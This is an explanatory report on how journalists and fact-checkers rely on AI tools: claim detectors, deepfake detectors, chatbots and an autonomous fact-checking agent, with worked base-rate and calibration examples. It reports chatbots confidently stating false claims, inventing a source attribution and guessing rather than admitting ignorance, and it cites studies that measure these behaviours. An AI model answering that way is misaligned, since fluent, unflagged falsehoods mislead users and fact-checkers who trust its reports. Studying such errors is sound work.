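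The road permit is also an easy case because it obviously has nothing to do with the moon. An editor is more likely to miss a difference in a date or number, especially during a live debate. The team could not guarantee that a politician had repeated exactly the same claim, so it labelled each summary "Related fact-check". This label was more honest than presenting the summary as a verdict on what the speaker had just said, but viewers had to judge how closely the two claims were related. Each summary stayed on the screen for 15 seconds, and the candidates might have made two more claims in that time.

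Gardener could not supply missing matches. During a Joe Biden news conference, Squash found only two matches in more than an hour, which Adair blamed on a shortage of published fact-checks. Squash might find several dozen matches in a speech by Trump, whom fact-checkers had covered heavily, and none in one by Andrew Yang, another presidential candidate. A viewer who took a blank screen as a sign of honesty would have been misled, because the number of matches depended on how much attention fact-checkers had given each politician.

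No published study seems to have measured how often professional fact-checkers accept wrong matches, and neither Meedan nor Full Fact appears to have published how many suggestions its users confirm and reject. Even a confirmation rate, like other counts of agreement, would not show how often users accept wrong matches. In the invented example, a perfect reviewer confirms 480 of the 550 suggestions and rejects the 70 wrong ones. Someone who rejected 70 suggestions at random would have the same confirmation rate but would accept about 61 of the 70 wrong matches.

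### What fact-checkers think claim detectors look for

Claim detectors usually score each sentence by how worthwhile it would be to check. ClaimBuster's scores run from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it on transcripts of US presidential debates from 1960 to 2012, in which students and other volunteers had marked the sentences that seemed checkable.

Users rarely know details like these. The Nigerian journalist in Warren and colleagues' study watched which sentences Full Fact's tool flagged in live debates and inferred that it picked out those with figures or superlatives such as "highest", "lowest" and "the best".

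His theory is plausible, because factual claims often contain figures and comparisons. But he based it only on the sentences the tool flagged. To test it, he would also have to count the superlatives and figures in the rest of the transcript, which the tool did not flag. If he is right, he can listen more carefully for claims that contain neither, such as a minister's denial that she ever met a lobbyist, but if he is wrong, he may relax during the passages where the tool misses claims. Warren and colleagues found that such theories helped people decide when to use a tool and how to judge its suggestions.

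They also warn that claim detectors could magnify existing biases in which claims fact-checkers choose, or introduce new ones. One way this could happen is through the choice of training labels. According to *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023), a common definition of a check-worthy claim is one whose truth would interest the "general public", and estimates of check-worthiness vary substantially with the question researchers ask the people labelling the data. A detector built on that definition could give a low score to a rumour that matters greatly to a small community.

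Feedback from fact-checkers corrects only some of these mistakes. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) describes developers using this feedback to update a detector. If fact-checkers comment only on the claims the detector flagged, developers will learn about its false alarms but not about the claims it missed.

### Alerts that journalists ignored

The best record of how professionals responded to a claim detector shows that they used it less over time. In January 2018 the Duke lab began sending fact-checkers daily emails of claims that ClaimBuster had scored highly. During that year's midterm election campaign, each email listed 25 statements from CNN and 25 from Twitter. *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) reports that fact-checkers at three national organisations published seven articles on claims from the emails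 in the first three months. The lab could trace only four more over the next seven months, although more people were receiving the emails by then.

The editor of PolitiFact said that she tended not to open the emails when she was busy, and that three-fourths of each one didn't interest her. Many of the statements came from CNN's own journalists, whom fact-checkers had little reason to check. This fits Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse, in which false alarms lead people to neglect a tool.

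Journalists who ignored the emails sometimes missed a good claim. The automated alerts had included a tweet by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company, but the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* fact-checked it because of a personal message from the lab, according to Adair and Stencel's Nieman Lab article. The lab later hired a student to pick the most promising claims and send them in a separate, livelier email. This made the alerts harder to ignore, but a journalist who read only the student's email would be relying on the student's judgement as well as ClaimBuster's selections.

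### How a ranked feed affects what gets checked

The journalists on Duke's mailing list could ignore the emails because they had other ways to find claims. Some fact-checkers now depend much more on monitoring tools. In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, a study of 16 professionals by Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024), ten said that at least 60% of the claims they checked came from such tools, and two of those ten said almost all did. The researchers sought out people with experience of these tools, so heavy reliance is probably less common in the profession as a whole. Fact-checkers who rely on tools this heavily are unlikely to check a claim that a tool ranks low.

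Two participants described the tool they used every day as a black box, because they did not know what determined its suggestions. The researchers built a prototype that let users adjust the ranking of a set of tweets about COVID-19. It had four sliders, for how verifiable, how likely to be false, how harmful and how interesting to the public a claim was. A classifier estimated the probability *P* that a tweet had each quality, the user gave each quality a weight *W* between 0 and 1, and the prototype ranked tweets by the score

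S = W₁²P₁² + W₂²P₂² + W₃²P₃² + W₄²P₄²

Suppose tweet A has a probability of 0.9 of being verifiable and 0.3 of being harmful, while tweet B has 0.4 and 0.9, and the user sets the other two sliders to zero. With a weight of 1 on verifiability and 0.5 on harm, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.36. If the user swaps the weights, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.85. In a long feed, the choice of weights could determine which tweet a fact-checker sees.

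The professionals disagreed about what should come first. Six said they would start with verifiable claims, but three from India put harm first, and one said his team would respond to a harmful statement with balancing opinions even if it was not something to fact-check directly. A single fixed ranking would suit one group better than the other. Participants rated public interest about as important as verifiability (4.50 and 4.44 on a five-point scale), but during the task they gave it an average weight of only 0.39, compared with 0.77 for verifiability.

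The classifiers were right only about 70–75% of the time. An early version of the prototype removed every tweet that a classifier rejected, which would have hidden many good candidates. The researchers changed it to rank all the tweets instead. Fact-checkers can now find every claim, but those who stop after the first few pages still won't see the rest.

Each participant used both the four sliders and a version with a single "checkworthy" ranking, picked out interesting claims, and then chose the best three. On average, 2.06 of those three came from the initial search with the four sliders, compared with 1.44 with the single ranking. The evidence for a real improvement is weak, because this was one of six comparisons, its p-value was 0.04, and in one place the researchers call the difference insignificant.

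As a group, participants chose a narrower range of claims when they had more control. Each initially picked about five claims with either version, but together they chose 43 different claims with the four sliders and 63 with the single ranking. More of them apparently chose the same tweets with the sliders, although the two versions used different sets of tweets, which may explain part of the gap.

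Participants could also write filters in plain language, which a language model then applied. With the four sliders, they ran an average of 2.56 searches before adding such a filter and 0.50 afterwards. One said a filter meant "one less thing" to type into the search bar. Everyone did the task in this order, so some may already have run all the searches they wanted. The researchers did not measure how many important claims participants missed with either version, which would have required someone to judge all the tweets independently.

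Most of the apparently non-professional users of *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* looked beyond the claims the software flagged. The 22 participants highlighted 161 claims in news articles, including 88 the AI had detected and 73 they added themselves. Two people investigated only claims the AI had detected. They also gave the fewest verdicts, four each, so they may have been doing as little as possible rather than trusting the detector to find every important claim.

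## How do journalists use a deepfake detector's score?

Fact-checkers tend to consult a deepfake detector when they are close to a verdict, so a wrong score can go almost directly into a published article. Most detectors return a percentage, which the fact-checker has to interpret. The evidence on how journalists use detectors is better than the evidence on claim matching, because researchers have watched journalists work with an unreliable detector.

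### The *Dungeons & Deepfakes* study

In *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran role-playing exercises with 24 US journalists, using a format borrowed from Dungeons & Dragons. A researcher described breaking-news stories in which it was hard to tell whether a video was authentic. The journalists said what they would do next, and each choice had consequences. They could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for newsrooms.

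Scott Morgan, the first reporter to play an early version, described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. He played an editor at a large news agency. A colleague showed him a video tweeted from Elon Musk's verified account, announcing that Musk was stepping down as head of Tesla. Morgan couldn't reach the company's front office, then called a contact who knew nothing about it. He also found that the supposed successor's account had posted only one tweet. Throughout, three buttons on the screen let him publish the story as real, publish it as fake or publish nothing. He held the story back while retweets increased and Tesla's shares fell 5%. It turned out that someone had hacked Musk's account.

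The journalists in the full study generally started with traditional methods such as contacting established sources, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). They turned to the detector after meeting obstacles such as a lack of time. They were more thorough with videos that could have a high social or political impact. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

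The journalists called their sources first, but that offers little protection from a wrong score when nobody answers, because they then have little to weigh against it. The detector therefore has the most influence on the decision to publish when a wrong score is hardest to catch. A wrong score can lead a journalist to publish a manipulated video as news or to dismiss a genuine one. Publishing nothing avoids both mistakes, but in the game it also let false stories spread uncorrected.

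Sohrawardi, who later adapted the game for training, also ran it with journalists in Bangladesh. In both countries, time pressure, the impact of the story and explicit suspicion about a video affected how journalists used the detector. Some showed automation bias and some showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence that fit what they already believed. These biases are evidently not limited to American newsrooms.

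All 24 US journalists in the study had access to the detector, so there was no unassisted baseline. This makes the study's most interesting finding especially hard to interpret, because a journalist who already thought a video was fake, and then saw a score that matched that view, might have published the same story without the tool. Role-play does at least let an observer see each step, including whether a player stops checking once the score appears.

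A game may also make people more careful than they would be at work. Morgan used DeFake in two later scenarios, and it rated both videos as probably fake, but he wrote that he mainly trusted his feeling that the circumstances were suspicious. He admitted that he was more readily suspicious in a game where he expected trickery. However, the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of a tool they had built. They recommended that developers release such tools more cautiously and train the people who use them.

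### How likely is a flagged video to be fake?

The chance that a flagged video is fake depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the proportion of fakes among the videos a newsroom submits. In an invented example, a newsroom runs 2,000 videos through a detector in a year, and 100 of them (5%) are fake. The detector flags 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real videos. That makes 90 correct flags and 190 wrong ones, so only 32% of the flagged videos are fake.

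The detector's developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but most of the detector's flags are wrong. Real videos outnumber fakes by 19 to one, so even though the detector flags only a small share of the real videos, these outnumber the fakes it catches. A newsroom that treated every flag as proof would call 190 real videos fake.

The same calculation is easier to reuse in the form of odds:

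odds of a fake after a flag = odds before × (share of fakes flagged ÷ share of real videos flagged)

For this detector the fraction is 90% ÷ 10%, or 9. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which a flag raises to 9 to 19, or a 32% probability that the video is fake. If half the submitted videos were fake, a flag would raise the odds from even to 9 to 1, or 90%. Fact-checkers mostly submit videos they already suspect, so their base rate is probably well above 5%. A newsroom that screens all its footage from a war zone may have a much lower base rate, in which case a flag would deserve much less weight.

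### When the score agrees with a hunch

The Indian fact-checker whom Warren and colleagues interviewed was about 50% sure that something was AI-generated, and became more confident when the tool agreed. Some increase in confidence was justified. If his 50% estimate was sound, a flag from the detector in the example would justify raising it to 90%.

But people can rarely check whether a feeling of being 50% sure is accurate. Suppose that only 20% of the videos that give the journalist this feeling are fake. The odds that one is fake are then 1 to 4, and a flag from the detector raises them to 9 to 4, or 69%. He would feel 90% sure that a flagged video was fake, but nearly a third of these videos would be real.

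The calculation also requires the hunch and the score to be independent pieces of evidence, and they may not be. If a blurred background made him suspicious and also caused the detector to flag the video, he is counting the blur twice. If the detector always flags videos with that kind of blur, the flag adds no information and he should still be 50% sure.

A surprising score also gives journalists a reason to check further, which they lack when the score matches their first impression. This may explain why Sohrawardi and colleagues saw over-reliance especially among journalists whose first impression the detector confirmed.

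### What a score of 65 or 74 means

A Polish director asked Warren and colleagues what separates a confidence score of 65 from one of 74. The question was reasonable, because a reader could take 74% to mean that AI made about three quarters of the picture. The score could also be an internal figure that rises with the strength of the signal but doesn't correspond to how often images with that score are fake.

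A calibrated score is the most useful kind. If a detector is calibrated, 74% of the items it scores at 74% are fake. But this holds only for the mix of real and fake items on which the developer tested it. If the developer used equal numbers of each, but only 5% of the items a newsroom checks are fake, the odds that an item with a given score is fake are 19 times lower in the newsroom than in the test.

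| Detector's score | Chance of a fake if half the items are fake | Chance of a fake if 5% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 9% |
| 74% | 74% | 13% |
| 96.9% | 96.9% | 62% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% |

In this newsroom, an item that scores 65 or 74 is probably real, so the difference between those scores hardly matters. But the difference between 96.9 and 99.9 matters a great deal, even though both look nearly certain.

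Hive's detector gave a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, a deepfake score of 96.9%. He had posted the clip, filmed in a café, to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users then circulated Hive's result as proof that he was dead, according to *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Comparisons with other footage of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background.

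A middling score can also mean that the detector was not trained on that kind of recording. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (2025), shirin anlen describes cases that journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups brought to WITNESS, an organisation that connects them with forensic experts. One was a leaked walkie-talkie transmission in which Sudanese military leaders allegedly ordered attacks on civilians. Analysts reported low confidence because the tools' training data had not included walkie-talkie audio. A fact-checker who saw only a score near 50% could not tell whether the type of recording was unfamiliar to the tool or the recording had mixed signs of manipulation. If the signs were mixed, she might wait for a better copy, but if the type was unfamiliar, she would need a different tool or a human specialist.

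### Does a second detector help?

Five of Warren and colleagues' ten participants said they compared the results of several AI tools on the same item. Two of them named Hive Moderation, DeepFake-O-Meter and TrueMedia. GIJN, an international network for investigative journalists, recommends combining several detection methods and treating the outcome as a probability that still needs editorial judgement.

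A second detector adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the invented example, suppose the newsroom runs a second detector with the same error rates on the 280 videos that the first one flagged.

| Results for the 2,000 videos | Fakes flagged | Real videos flagged | Share of flagged videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Both flag, errors independent | 81 | 19 | 81% |
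| Both flag, half the false alarms shared | 81 | 95 | 46% |
| Both flag, second repeats the first's errors | 90 | 190 | 32% |

Two detectors' errors are independent if the real videos that fool the first are no more likely than other real videos to fool the second. Agreement between the detectors is then strong evidence. But detectors trained on similar data may both mistake compression for manipulation, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence. In the last row, the fact-checker has two results to cite, but their agreement adds no evidence.

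The way a fact-checker consults several detectors can make a flag even less reliable. A fact-checker who suspects a video is fake might try up to three independent detectors, stopping as soon as one flags it and ignoring any earlier results that disagreed. Almost every fake would be flagged, but so would 27% of real videos, because each has up to three chances to be flagged by mistake. A video flagged this way would be fake only 16% of the time, half the figure for a single detector.

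A journalist who counts every result can learn from a disagreement between the two detectors. If their errors are independent, a flag from one and a clear result from the other cancel out exactly in this example, so the chance of a fake remains at the original 5%. She then knows that the detectors cannot settle the question and that she needs other evidence.

Journalists do get conflicting results from detectors. Public detectors gave conflicting and inconclusive results for two versions of a viral image of Mexico's President López Obrador with the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. According to anlen, more advanced tools resolved the case with high confidence, but local journalists rarely have access to them. Detectors also disagreed about an image of a wounded Ukrainian soldier that pro-Russian accounts had spread. Analysts settled that case partly by tracing related accounts and finding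 other images in the same style.

### How accurate detectors are now

Blachez and colleagues tested five detectors in April and May 2026. They chose 15 genuine images related to the war between the United States and Iran, mostly from news organisations, and made two altered versions of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. One version only improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the other changed the image's meaning, for example by adding smoke or replacing a flag. They used the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted any score of 50% or more as a detection, so scores of 65% and 74% would have counted the same.

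| Detector | Genuine images flagged (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Major edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

For Hive's result on major edits, NewsGuard gives both a count of nine and a rate of 73%, which would be 11.

ScamAI advertises an accuracy of about 95%, but it flagged 40% of the genuine images and 80% of the major edits. If these results held generally, a flag from ScamAI would only double the odds of a major edit, while a flag from AI or Not would multiply them by 15. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes on the genuine images, but Sightengine passed ten of the 15 major edits as real. A result of "real" from Sightengine would therefore be weak evidence that a picture was unedited.

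Fifteen images are too few to estimate these rates precisely. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of genuine images would still get all 15 right about one time in five. The images also came from a war, and ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that conflict images often combine blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, which can cause false flags.

This may be why the *New York Times* reached a more favourable conclusion about genuine images. Stuart Thompson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots for *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). The tools identified real images better than fake ones. Many caught a simple AI-generated picture of two people laughing, but they struggled with one of an invented seaside port that had few visible signs of AI. Most also missed AI edits to real photographs, including an altered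 picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

As a group, the detectors NewsGuard tested also did better on real images, wrongly flagging 13% of them but passing about a quarter of the major edits as real. Individual tools differed. Hive and Sightengine missed some major edits but flagged no genuine images, while the other three made more errors on genuine images than on major edits. A newsroom therefore has to test its own detector on the kind of material it handles to learn whether a flag or a clear result is more reliable. Few of the tools in the *Times* test could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results.

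For audio, the newspaper found that two detectors, from Sensity and Resemble.ai, recognised AI voices and music with high confidence even after heavy alteration. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* had been more pessimistic, citing a 2023 analysis in which audio detectors performed impressively on recordings like those they had trained on but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Audio detectors have probably improved since then, but unfamiliar recordings remain difficult. In a Cambodian case that anlen describes, some tools could not analyse a leaked recording because they did not support Khmer. Background noise and heavy compression also interfered with the models' analysis.

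NewsGuard's results also offer some evidence on whether a second detector helps. At least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, so the tools do not all make the same mistakes, but their errors may still be related. ScamAI wrongly flagged six genuine images and ZeroGPT three, but these totals don't show how many images both tools got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about one image on average. If blur or contrast fooled both tools, all three of ZeroGPT's errors could be among ScamAI's six.

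Detectors also disagree partly because their developers have different ideas of what they should flag. ScamAI flagged 14 of the 15 lightly edited images, while Hive flagged four. ScamAI's co-founder said that it treats any AI filter on a real image as AI manipulation. Sightengine's founder said that its basic model looks for images that AI has generated entirely or edited heavily. A fact-checker who compares ScamAI's score with Sightengine's may therefore be comparing measures of different things.

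### When AI has edited a real picture

A detector can correctly find that AI altered a picture even though the event in it took place as shown. In November 2026 Ro Khanna, a US congressman from California, posted a photograph of himself and his father watching football on television. The American fact-checking organisation Lead Stories reported in *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) that OpenAI's verification tool had found SynthID, a hidden watermark that certain image generators add to their output. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photographs, and he posted another version with those photographs blocked out.

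Lead Stories ran the second version through the OpenAI tool, which found no watermark, and through Hive, which rated the image as unlikely to contain AI-generated content. Lead Stories also compared the two pictures and concluded that AI had not generated the original scene. The first result was correct, since an OpenAI tool had processed the file. But a fact-checker who took the watermark as proof that AI had invented the scene would have published a false verdict.

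Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* describes the same confusion in a legal case in Georgia. Blurred sections and a red circle around a key area led an analysis to flag a video presented as evidence against protesters. The forensic experts who work with WITNESS explained that the blurring and the circle were standard edits.

Watermark detectors can apparently raise false alarms too. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images from politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. The denials alone are weak evidence, because people may not know that an app used AI to sharpen a picture. But Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong.

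No professional fact-checker in these cases published a wrong verdict because of a detector. The people misled were mostly social media users, and in the Khanna and Google cases fact-checkers investigated the result and explained it. But these are the cases most likely to become public. A newsroom may never learn that it wrongly called an unknown person's video fake. If it holds back a true story because of a high score, there is no article for anyone to correct.

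Journalists can make shared errors less likely by combining tools that work differently. In *Image Claiming To Show Fertility Signs Is AI-Generated* (2026), Lead Stories cited a 99.9% score from Hive and a watermark found by Google's tool. Hive's tool estimates whether an image looks AI-generated, while Google's checks for a mark that a generator added on purpose. If compression causes Hive's tool to make a mistake, there is no obvious reason it would also cause Google's to detect a watermark that isn't there. The image also had misspelled labels, which any reader could see.

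*FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Damage From Folding On iPhone Duo* (2026), a fact-check by Lead Stories, reports that two online detectors found signs of generative AI in a viral picture of a badly worn folding phone. Both detectors could have made the same mistake, but Lead Stories also found earlier versions of the picture on social media in which the damage was much less pronounced. Readers can compare those versions without knowing how either detector works.

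## How much weight does a chatbot's answer deserve?

A deepfake detector usually returns only a score, while a chatbot can give a fact-checker a verdict with reasons and links. The weight a chatbot's answer deserves depends on how often the chatbot is right and whether someone checking the answer would notice a mistake.

In an invented example, checking an answer takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Publishing a wrong verdict costs the organisation 25 hours of work on complaints and corrections. Checking is worthwhile when

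chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking

With these numbers, checking is worthwhile if more than one in 80 answers (1.25%) are wrong, so even a chatbot that is right 98% of the time needs checking before publication. But if the fact-checker only wants an idea of where to look, and a bad idea wastes half an hour, checking the idea first is worthwhile only if more than about 62% of such ideas are bad.

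A more accurate chatbot can lead to more wrong verdicts if its errors are harder to spot. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and fact-checkers catch 80% of the errors, 2% of the final verdicts are wrong. If a second chatbot gets only 5% of answers wrong but fact-checkers catch just 20% of its errors, 4% of the final verdicts are wrong.

Links make errors easier to see only if the fact-checker opens them and compares the page with the claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, which found that about one in nine of their factual claims had no support in the cited sources.

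### How chatbots handle false claims

Full Fact (2026) began asking chatbots about false claims and fake images in February, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. The models included Grok and Gemini. The errors included misinformation about wars, royal quarrels and AI-generated images, including one about an incident with a window on a Ryanair flight. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims.

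Errors made after a fact-check is published are more surprising, because the right answer was already online. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models relevant summaries of PolitiFact articles along with each claim. The best setup's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Since models can evidently use a fact-check when they have one, a chatbot that repeats a claim after publication has probably failed to find the article or given it too little weight, so it makes sense to search for earlier fact-checks separately.

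We can't calculate an error rate from 39 errors without knowing the total number of answers. That count would be alarming among 100 answers and minor among 10,000. NPR's experiment with NewsGuard in July 2026 does give a rate. The researchers took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the event had happened, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" On average, six chatbots with web access correctly debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

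NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted how often a chatbot failed to challenge the falsehood at all, and how often every relevant link on a search engine's first page repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. A fact-checker who avoids chatbots and reads only the first page of search results could therefore be worse off, although a professional would normally search further.

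Both tests concentrated on false claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would do very well on them but would be useless to a fact-checker. Chatbots do make the mistake of rejecting genuine material. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok also labelled a real photograph of the Glasgow fire as AI-generated.

On more ordinary questions, the errors can be less obvious. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects that included voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A fact-checker could open an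 official source for such an answer and still miss the error by overlooking the source's date or the country it covers.

### An agent that checked 82 photographs overnight

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, is much more optimistic. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an agent he built to carry out a series of searches and comparisons without a person directing each one. He tuned it on a couple of hundred examples, then gave it 82 new photographs from X, some authentic and some fake, and let it run overnight.

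One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent could not read the picture's SynthID watermark, so it looked for other evidence. It found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children and found that the Xbox version was not released until June 2005.

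Another picture showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which he wore a T-shirt and a miniskirt. Readers can confirm for themselves that the paper in his hand, a white car and the pattern on a wall are the same in both images.

Caulfield went through all 82 checks the next morning. He called them brilliant and "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do", and did not identify any wrong verdicts. He added a SynthID check by hand to a couple of them. In one case, it found a watermark in a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened. According to the resulting text, the watermark did not show which part of the picture AI had made or changed, and Kennedy really did wear a brace.

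He also wrote that the agent's work requires human validation. He gave no error rate and did not say whether he had opened every link. He had read the agent's conclusions before judging them, so automation bias could have affected his judgment. Even if all 82 verdicts were right, the true error rate could be several per cent, because a tool that is wrong 3.6% of the time would still get 82 in a row right about one time in 20.

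Caulfield's results are compatible with Full Fact's, because an agent that searches for hours can find evidence that a chatbot answering one question would miss. Many of his 82 checks also drew on older fact-checks, and he pointed out that most human fact-checking does too. New claims with little reliable coverage are harder to check.

He concluded that fact-checking already starts with AI, and predicted that by mid-2027 every fact-checker would be supervising "a largely batched, AI-driven process". Demand for faster methods is growing. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026).

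But the need to verify an agent's work limits how much time it can save. Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work* requires staff to verify AI-assisted research fully before using it. The Kennedy check had eight links. If full verification took 15 minutes per photograph, the 82 checks would need more than 20 hours of human work. To publish them all the same day, a newsroom would need several people or have to check less carefully.

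### What a blind comparison would add

Researchers could test Caulfield's claim that the agent outperforms people by having the agent and professional fact-checkers separately check the same new photographs. An editor would put the results into one format so that judges could not tell which came from the agent. The judges would also need independent evidence of the right answers, because a well-written check can be persuasive but wrong.

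This would give an error rate for the agent and a baseline for people working without it, and would show whether the agent misses things that people find. It would need more than 82 photographs, because chance could easily explain a difference as small as 78 right for the agent and 74 for the fact-checkers.

Even if an agent won the blind comparison, its supervisors might still be misled by its errors. To measure this over-reliance, researchers could also ask another group of fact-checkers to review the agent's output, including some verdicts the researchers know are wrong.

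### How often models guess

How much trust a chatbot's answer deserves depends on the model, because leading models behave very differently when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining on questions it cannot answer correctly. It published the rates below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

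The last two columns show what the rates would mean for a user if each model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The models' real accuracy differs.

| Model | Guesses when it does not know | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 236 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 200 | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 44 | 93% |
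| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 | 97% |

If the models were equally knowledgeable, an answer from the one that guesses least would deserve far more weight. But a model can have a low guessing rate without being knowledgeable, since one that declined every question would never guess.

The ranking of the models also depends on the test. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which evaluates answers about the news, ChatGPT was the most accurate, with at least one factual error in about 9% of its answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best average score for source quality, so good sources don't guarantee an accurate answer. A newsroom should test models on the kinds of claims it checks, as it should with detectors.

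Subject matters too. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time.

An older study, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), tested models on 61,514 fact-checked claims. GPT-4o declined to classify 43% of the claims and was right on 73% of the rest. A small Llama model declined 10% and was right on 63% of the rest. The Llama model therefore gave more correct answers (about 56% of all claims, compared with 42%), but also more than twice as many wrong ones (33% compared with 15%). A fact-checker who sees a refusal can look elsewhere, but may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

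According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of test questions in August 2024 but none a year later, as they began to search the web. They repeated false information 35% of the time in the later test, almost twice as often as before. Users who remembered chatbots admitting they didn't know something could have assumed that the new answers were reliable.

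### Why fluent answers hide errors

People who are unsure often hesitate or qualify what they say. A language model can write as fluently about something made up as about a fact, so fluency is weak evidence of accuracy.

In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center tested whether AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times, according to the German broadcaster DW, so at least 119 wrong answers carried no warning. Current models are much better, but users still cannot assume that an answer without a warning is right.

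Some warnings are also easy to miss. In the NPR experiment, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its warning that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. Someone who stopped after the first few lines would have seen the attribution but not the warning.

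The best recent experiment on conversational style, by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State, involved lay users (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The researchers told 477 people online that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it a prompt from a prepared set and received incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants then rated the chatbot's credibility.

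The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was, and participants found the more conversational version more credible. They also varied what accompanied the answer: a small warning icon, a verification button that users had to click, an optional button, or nothing. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

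People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the button may not account for all of their lower trust. The chatbot's information was also always wrong, so any loss of trust was an improvement, and the experiment could not show whether verification helps people keep their trust in a correct answer. Fact-checkers say they routinely open a chatbot's sources, which should protect them better than an icon, but this study did not test them.

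Caulfield told NPR that it is almost always worth asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, because the second answer is usually better. But users have little reason to ask again when the first answer is fluent.

### Is distrust now the bigger mistake?

Rejecting a correct answer can also produce a false verdict. In November 2025, PolitiFact examined Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grokipedia correctly stated that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel Prize ceremony. PolitiFact wrote that this appeared to be wrong, because the medicine prize had come first in recent years.

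In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Caulfield describes putting the sentence into Deep Background, a long set of instructions he had written for a paid version of Claude. Claude found the sentence was right. The Nobel committees announce the medicine prize first, but the ceremony starts with physics. Caulfield confirmed this with the official programme and a video of the ceremony. PolitiFact then checked with the Nobel Foundation and updated its article.

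This was under-reliance, although PolitiFact had good reason to doubt a sentence without a citation. Caulfield suspects that people who expect AI to invent things stop investigating too early, but he stressed that he did not know how this mistake happened. A second opinion from AI might not have helped. The free version of Google's AI Mode made the same mistake as PolitiFact, so a journalist who tried only that version would have become more confident in the error. The paid version gave the right answer.

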